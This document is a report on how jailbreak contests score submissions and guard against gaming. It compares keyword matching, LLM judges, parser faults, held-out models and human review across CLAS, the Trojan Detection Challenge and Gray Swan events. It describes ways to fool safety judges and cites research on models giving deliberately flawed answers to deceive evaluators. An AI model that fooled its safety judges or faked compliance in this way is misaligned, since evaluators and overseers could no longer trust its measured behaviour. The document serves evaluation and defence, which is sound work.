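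That result concerns classifiers and synonym swaps, so the drop may not be the same size for jailbreaks of chat models, but the lesson about thresholds still applies. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 may be strict under one embedding model and lenient under another, and organisers can find out which only by comparing the scores with human ratings.

Models are also known to have difficulty with word order. *PAWS*, a 2019 paper by Zhang, Baldridge and He, introduced a large set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier collections of paraphrases got fewer than 40 per cent of the pairs right. Adding pairs of this kind to the training data raised accuracy to 85 per cent. A model can therefore learn to detect changes in word order, which is impossible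 with a word count because it discards the order before making any comparison.

Negation causes similar trouble. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh found in 2023 that learned measures of text quality are insensitive to it, and they built a version of BLEURT that responds to negation better. BODEGA uses the standard version for its semantic factor. A contest that relied on it might give a high semantic score to a prompt that asks how not to prune a rose when the original asks how to prune one. Organisers can test for this before a contest by scoring pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, a swapped order or a changed verb, alongside faithful paraphrases that share few words.

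Even a measure that passes such a test may do worse once entrants optimise against it, since their prompts will not resemble the test pairs. Nöther and colleagues therefore added a manual check to cosine similarity. For each method, they took 100 prompts whose answers a classifier had marked as toxic and checked whether each answer was still related to the reference prompt. This can catch a prompt that keeps the original words but gets an answer about something else. A sample of 100 is large enough to expose a method that routinely changes the request but too small to rank two teams a few points apart, because if 80 of the answers are related, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

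## Gaming that closeness rules leave open, and other safeguards

Token preservation, token caps, perplexity budgets and similarity scores all apply to the submitted prompt, but most points in a jailbreak contest depend on the target model's response and the judge's rating of it. An entrant can therefore obey every closeness rule and still earn points for an answer that reveals nothing harmful.

In the earlier example, a model refuses baking questions and the original prompt is "Tell me how to bake a lemon cake." One entrant keeps those words and adds a recipe for the model to copy out. Another gets the model to write confidently about "the secret of a perfect crumb" without giving any quantities or an oven temperature, and the judge mistakes the tone for substance. A third gets a poem about lemons, which counts as a success if the scoring program checks only whether the model refused.

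The usual way to check for refusals is keyword matching, which passes any answer that contains none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute, and entrants can run it themselves. But it passes the poem, which contains no refusal phrase, and fails an answer that gives the whole recipe after opening with "I'm sorry this is so long". In the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled a set of prompts and answers, and a keyword-matching judge wrongly accepted 23 per cent of the answers that were not jailbreaks.

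### How CLAS changed its scoring

The CLAS guidelines combined keyword matching with a model's judgement. If $K$ is the keyword score and $H$ is the judge's harmfulness score, the jailbreak score was

$$J = 0.5\,K + 0.5\,H.$$

Entrants had noticed problems with the judge before the testing phase. In early October 2024, Koo Roi reported that it sometimes refused to rate a harmful answer, and that the scoring code then gave the answer zero. The most harmful answers were probably the most likely to trigger refusals, so the best jailbreaks could have received the lowest scores. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens could also interrupt the judging. The organisers promised a more powerful judge and a limit on the length of text it would evaluate.

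One of the teams that complained about low scores in the testing phase had asked GPT-4 to rate its answers and got high ratings. On 26 October, the day the track was due to close, Xiang told entrants that the jailbreak score came from the judge alone, with no keyword matching. He wrote that some teams had designed their methods to suppress refusal phrases, so the organisers would restore keyword matching that evening and make it count for half the jailbreak score.

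The organisers cleared the leaderboard, moved the deadline to 28 October and gave each team two more submissions. They planned to re-evaluate only each team's latest entry, but agreed to re-evaluate every entry after entrants objected that the latest might not be the best. They also extended the other two tracks, then reversed that decision about two hours later after complaints that the problem had not affected those tracks. One entrant, who followed the website and GitHub instead of the mailing list, had used up his attempts before learning of the change.

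Yang (2024), in *Track 1 New Submission*, reported waiting more than two hours for a score from the re-evaluation. The organisers cited the volume of submissions and said they would release the evaluation details after the competition.

Their explanations are hard to reconcile. According to the 26 October message, there was no keyword matching. The next day, Xiang wrote that the testing phase used exactly the same metric as the development phase, apart from the different judge and the held-out model. Xiang may have been describing the restored scoring, but did not make this clear.

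Restoring the keyword score was fair to teams that had relied on the guidelines, but it also increased the reward for merely avoiding refusal phrases. Jailbreak success had a weight of 0.84 in the total, so the keyword half was worth 0.42. A lemon poem with no refusal phrases would get that 0.42 even if the judge gave it zero. A complete recipe that opened with an apology would get no keyword points, but it would get 0.42 from the judge if it received full marks. The two would then tie if their prompts were equally similar to the original.

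Tian, an entrant, still preferred to use both measures. Tian wrote that some answers contain refusal words and still get good ratings, while others avoid those words but are not very good. This is a reasonable argument for combining the measures, but adding the scores lets a high keyword score make up for a harmless answer. Multiplying them would give the poem a score of zero, but it would do the same to the recipe with the apology.

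### The complaint about the score parser

A few hours before the organisers announced the change, Fadi Hassan suggested another explanation for the low scores. In Koo Roi's thread about the testing phase, he wrote that the scoring code looked for the judge's rating after the label "#thescore:". When he ran Gemma-2B-it as the judge on his own computer, it wrote "#score:" instead, so the code missed the rating and scored the answer zero for harmfulness. He listed other variants that could cause the same error, including capital letters and asterisks for bold type, and proposed that the code convert the judge's reply to lower case and accept several labels.

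Hassan had seen this happen only with his local judge. He suspected that the hidden judge behaved similarly, but the organisers confirmed only that it was a different model.

Removing the keyword score is enough to explain the drop in his score, without a parser fault. His local jailbreak score of 0.69 included almost 0.5 for avoiding refusal phrases, which implies a judge's score of about 0.39. His 0.44 on the leaderboard came entirely from the judge. Some ratings may still have gone missing, since the hidden judge might have scored his answers higher than his local judge did.

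This kind of parser is easy to fix. When the program can't read a reply, it can count the failure and ask the judge again instead of recording a zero. If organisers publish that count, entrants can tell a technical fault from a low rating.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge gives a false positive when it accepts an answer that should fail, and a false negative when it misses a successful jailbreak. Entrants who game the score rely on false positives, while false negatives lower honest entrants' scores.

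*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on an automated attack, tests three judges on 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct, were 86, 66 and 62 per cent. The paper estimates a false positive rate of about 0.12 and a false negative rate of about 0.15, and derives an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the measured success rate.

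So small an error is possible only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. If the true success rate is $p$, a judge with these error rates reports

$$p(1 - 0.15) + (1 - p) \cdot 0.12 = 0.12 + 0.73\,p.$$

The result is within 2.5 points of the truth only when $p$ is between about 35 and 54 per cent. A team with a true rate of 10 per cent appears to have 19, and a team with 90 appears to have 78. The judge still ranks the teams correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. But suppose two teams have true success rates of 60 and 55 per cent, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the first team's failures and 25 per cent of the second's. With the same false negative rate, the reported rates are 53 and 58 per cent, so the weaker team wins.

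Answers without refusal phrases are particularly hard to judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 of them from GPT-4o mini, using 11 jailbreak methods. They counted an answer as a success only if it understood the original question and gave a complete, clear and relevant reply. By that standard, 73 were successes. They then compared their own judging method with several others. With their percentages converted to counts, some of the results are:

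| Judging method | Answers accepted | Correctly accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 330 | 73 | 22% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| JailbreakRadar's judge | 305 | 72 | 29% |
| PastTense's judge | 138 | 55 | 69% |
| HarmBench, prompted model | 112 | 59 | 80% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 116 | 62 | 80% |
| JailMeter, final step only | 77 | 55 | 88% |
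| JailMeter | 74 | 69 | 97% |

The first row follows from how the researchers selected the answers. Giving half the score for avoiding refusal phrases is generous, because more than three quarters of these answers would have earned that half without doing what the original question asked.

Accuracy alone is misleading here. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified none of the answers as successes and was still 78 per cent accurate, because most of the answers were failures. The HarmBench classifier was only slightly more accurate, but it found 62 of the 73 successes. Some of the older judges are also at a disadvantage because they apply other criteria, such as whether a text violates a safety policy, rather than the one Huang and colleagues used for their labels.

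A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), reached a harsher conclusion. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels of answers produced by several kinds of attack, and finds that the judges' performance often fell to near chance. The labellers saw the original prompt without the attacker's changes. However, they labelled only answers that another automated judge had marked as harmful, because most of the rest were plain refusals and would have been too expensive to check. The sample therefore contains many difficult cases, and the result doesn't show that these judges perform near chance on ordinary answers.

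The audit also found that false positives disproportionately inflated the results of an attack called Best-of-N, which generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 12 per cent of failed answers, and its errors are independent, ten attempts give a 72 per cent chance of at least one false success. Real errors are probably not independent, since some requests are harder to judge than others, but an automated search can make thousands of attempts.

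*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that people confirm as harmful. If the reported rate is 60 per cent and people confirm half of the accepted answers, the corrected rate is 30 per cent. This correction removes false successes but does not restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. A contest would have to measure precision separately for each team, because the teams' attacks differ.

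A judge that is reliable on one set of answers may be unreliable on another. The 2025 thesis used Llama Guard because it had the lowest false positive rate of the judges tested. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge made fewer false alarms but often agreed poorly with people. The two studies used different answers and may have used different versions of Llama Guard. Organisers would learn more by testing a judge on a few hundred labelled answers to their own prompts than by relying on published accuracy figures.

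Style can also change a verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. When they deliberately altered the answers, some judges classified every harmful one as safe. These errors would hurt an entrant, who wants the judge to classify the answer as harmful. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tests for errors in both directions by adding fixed sentences around an answer without changing its content. These sentences changed safety judges' verdicts, and writing them required no access to the judge.

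The target model may also mislead the judge without the entrant's help. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes models instructed to give deliberately flawed answers instead of refusing, such as a lemon cake recipe with ten spoonfuls of salt. The paper calls a fake high-quality if a judge cannot tell it from a genuine answer without trying it out. A contest that rewards only useful instructions should reject the salty recipe, but one that measures willingness to comply may accept it. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* ignored technical errors if the model was trying to comply.

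People don't agree perfectly either. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-5-mini, with two human annotators on 288 answers. The judge agreed with one annotator on 82 per cent of the answers and with the other on 81 per cent, but the annotators agreed with each other on only 76 per cent. The paper treats this as evidence that the judge is reliable. It could equally mean that the instructions left too much open, since if the people defining success disagree about an answer, there is no clear sense in which the judge can be right about it.

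### Judging the answer against the original prompt

Organisers can avoid some false positives by giving the judge the original prompt and asking whether the answer fulfils it, much as the SaTML backdoor contest did with its scoring model. This excludes both the swap from baking to buying and the lemon poem, so it checks for changed requests more directly than any comparison between the prompts.

JailMeter does this in stages. One model call splits the answer into small units of meaning, and another selects the units that bear on the original question. Two further calls rate the selection for relevance and conciseness, with scores $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $s_{\text{con}}$ between 0 and 1. The program combines them as

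$$Q = s_{\text{rel}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{con}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for irrelevant text. It revises the selection until $Q$ stops improving or the program reaches a fixed number of rounds. A final call compares the selected evidence with the original question and decides whether the jailbreak succeeded.

Most of this procedure can be skipped with some loss of accuracy. The final call by itself identifies the intent of the original question, summarises the answer and checks whether the summary satisfies that intent. It was right on 88 per cent of the answers, more than any of the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested. They also trained a small model to do the whole job in one pass, and it was 95 per cent accurate. The same team designed the method, collected the test answers and wrote the criterion for labelling them, so accuracy may be lower on another contest's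 answers.

In the same comparison, Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods, and several had much lower success rates than their original papers reported. These methods restate a request, split it up or revise it repeatedly, which can change its meaning. The target model then answers willingly but does not provide what the original question asked for. An automated method can therefore end up with an easier request without anyone intending to cheat.

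A judge that sees only the original prompt and the answer can't tell whether the model wrote the cake recipe itself or copied it from the entrant's prompt. To catch copying, the judge also needs to see the submitted prompt, but this lets the entrant address the judge directly. Organisers can reduce that risk by using a separate program to measure the overlap between the submitted prompt and the answer. The program would catch a verbatim copy but might miss one that the model had translated or rephrased.

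Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack their judge by supplying misleading evidence or exploiting its output format. Showing a judge the original prompt gives it a better question to answer but does not make it secure.

### Rules about who wrote the answer

Gray Swan addresses copying by requiring the model to generate most of the harmful information itself. In an undated contest with five anonymous models, the rule also covers reformatting, and Gray Swan warns that entrants who break it may be disqualified on review. Because the rule says "most", an entrant could supply the ingredients for the cake and have the model add the method, and a reviewer would have to decide which part contained more of the information.

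Human review matters in that contest because the automatic grader evaluates only the latest turn of the conversation. If an entrant supplied the recipe several messages earlier, the grader might not be able to detect that the model's answer was a copy.

Parody and satire do not count either. Gray Swan requires a serious attempt at a helpful answer, with complete and practical steps when the request is for instructions. The company says it has checked that the models can answer the requests, so an entrant cannot blame a failure on a model's lack of knowledge. The parody ban excludes, for example, a joke recipe that mentions flour and lemons but would never produce a cake. The ban places little burden on entrants, although graders may disagree about whether an answer is a parody or a poor but serious attempt.

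Gray Swan also bans scripts and bots, which makes it much harder to try thousands of variants until one produces a judging error, but doesn't prevent such errors. At its 2025 contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, Gray Swan allowed unlimited attempts and told entrants immediately whether the grader had accepted a submission. A patient person could learn the grader's weaknesses from that feedback.

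The ban also means that the contest doesn't measure automated attacks like those entered in CLAS, which developers need to know about too. The Trojan Detection Challenge, by contrast, required fully automated methods in its red-teaming track. Organisers who want to test automated attacks therefore have to limit judging errors in some other way.

Entrants at DEF CON could appeal to human judges if the grader rejected a valid jailbreak. Appeals help honest entrants but do little against gaming, because entrants are unlikely to appeal when the grader wrongly accepts their answer. So organisers also have to check accepted entries, and can start with the ones that would win prizes.

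### Hidden models and bans on exploiting the judge

Testing prompts on a held-out target model shows whether a jailbreak transfers, but not whether the prompt kept the original request. An easy request or an instruction to copy a recipe will probably succeed on the held-out model too.

A held-out judge makes it harder to tailor answers to one judge's habits, but secrecy offers little protection against weaknesses that many judges share. The fixed sentences in *Style Over Substance* needed no access to a judge. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. CLAS entrants could not reproduce their scores, and Tian's team changed its method partly because it mistakenly believed the organisers were using a longer list of refusal phrases at that point.

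Organisers can tell entrants what counts as a success while keeping the judge secret. During the development phase of the Trojan Detection Challenge, Mazeika published draft success criteria and said that the automatic classifiers were largely designed to follow them. Entrants also received sample answers that the classifiers had accepted. The *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* now includes instructions for testing methods on the held-out data and classifiers, so that researchers can compare their scores with the official ones.

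A ban on attacking the judge covers tricks that organisers did not foresee. The closest examples come from the same series of contests. In 2022, after an entrant found a loophole in another track's validation networks, the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Addition to the competition rules* prohibited the use of features that are "clearly loopholes", such as differences in Python classes that accidentally revealed information. The 2023 rule against artificially boosting diversity, which the entrant bbussmann questioned in a forum post, applied the same idea to a scoring formula.

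Rules like these are hard to enforce. Text that addresses the judge directly is an obvious violation, but an entrant who uses an automated search to maximise a judge's score may exploit the judge's errors without knowing it. The organisers would then have to decide whether that counts as an attack. They can avoid arguing about intentions by disqualifying the answer instead of the entrant. If human reviewers find nothing harmful in an answer, it earns no points, however the entrant produced it.

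### Reading entries by hand

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) used automatic classifiers to choose ten teams and human labels to rank them. That July, Mantas Mazeika announced that success rates in the final ranking would come only from manual evaluation. An entrant could reach the top ten by exploiting the classifiers but could not win a prize that way unless the human annotators made the same mistakes.

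The organisers also doubled the planned sample from 250 to 500 test cases per team. For a success rate near 50 per cent, this reduces the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to about 4.

If each of the three annotators makes independent errors 10 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong in about 3 per cent of cases. Voting helps less when they all misunderstand the same rule, so the organisers decided in advance how to label several difficult cases. According to Mazeika, harmful answers with warnings attached and code with mistakes could count, but very short answers could not. Each annotator also labelled roughly the same number of cases from every team, so that a strict annotator would not put one team at a disadvantage.

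Manual review takes time. The testing phase closed on 5 November, and Mazeika reported a week later that the organisers were still evaluating the red-teaming entries. They announced the winners at a workshop on 16 December. Reviewing only the top ten keeps the work manageable, but it cannot help a team that the classifiers wrongly ranked eleventh. A contest could also review a few randomly chosen entries from below the cut-off to estimate how often this happens.

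### Which safeguard stops which kind of gaming

In this table, "blocked" means that an entrant gains nothing from the trick if the organisers apply the safeguard correctly. "Different request" covers the swap from baking to buying and the poem that uses the original words as its title. Each row shows the effect of one safeguard on its own.

| Safeguard | Different request | Answer supplied in prompt | Harmless answer that pleases the judge | Harmless answer without refusal words |
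|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token preservation | Made harder | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Cap on added tokens | Untouched | Made harder | Untouched | Untouched |
| Perplexity budget | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder | Untouched |
| Similarity score | Made harder | Made harder | Untouched | Untouched |
| Model must produce most of the content | Untouched | Blocked | Untouched | Untouched |
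| Ban on parody | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder | Made harder |
| Ban on automation | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder | Untouched |
| Entrants' right of appeal | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Held-out target | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Held-out judge | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder | Untouched |
| Ban on attacking the judge | Untouched | Untouched | Made harder | Untouched |
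| Judge compares answer with original | Blocked | Untouched | Made harder | Blocked |
| People read both prompts and the answer | Blocked | Blocked | Made harder | Blocked |

The perplexity budget makes gaming the judge harder only when the entrant relies on strange text. An odd string that the prompt gives the target model to repeat may exceed the budget, but fluent flattery will not. Human readers make this kind of gaming harder but don't prevent it, because they may accept a plausible recipe that nobody has tried to bake.

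### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Recent contests have mostly relied on checking the answer. The 2025 ATLAS challenge supplied fixed harmful prompts but required only that the output match their topic. At DEF CON that year, Gray Swan let entrants write freely over any number of turns. Its only incentive for brevity was a $250 prize for the successful submission with the fewest tokens, counting both the entrant's messages and the model's. In a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan had entrants chat with anonymous AI agents and try to make them break stated rules. Zindi's 2026 challenge also let entrants choose their own wording.

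None of these four contests required submitted prompts to stay close to an original. Three had no original wording to preserve, so they could not have used a closeness rule. Other organisers may still use such rules, as four contests are too few to show otherwise.
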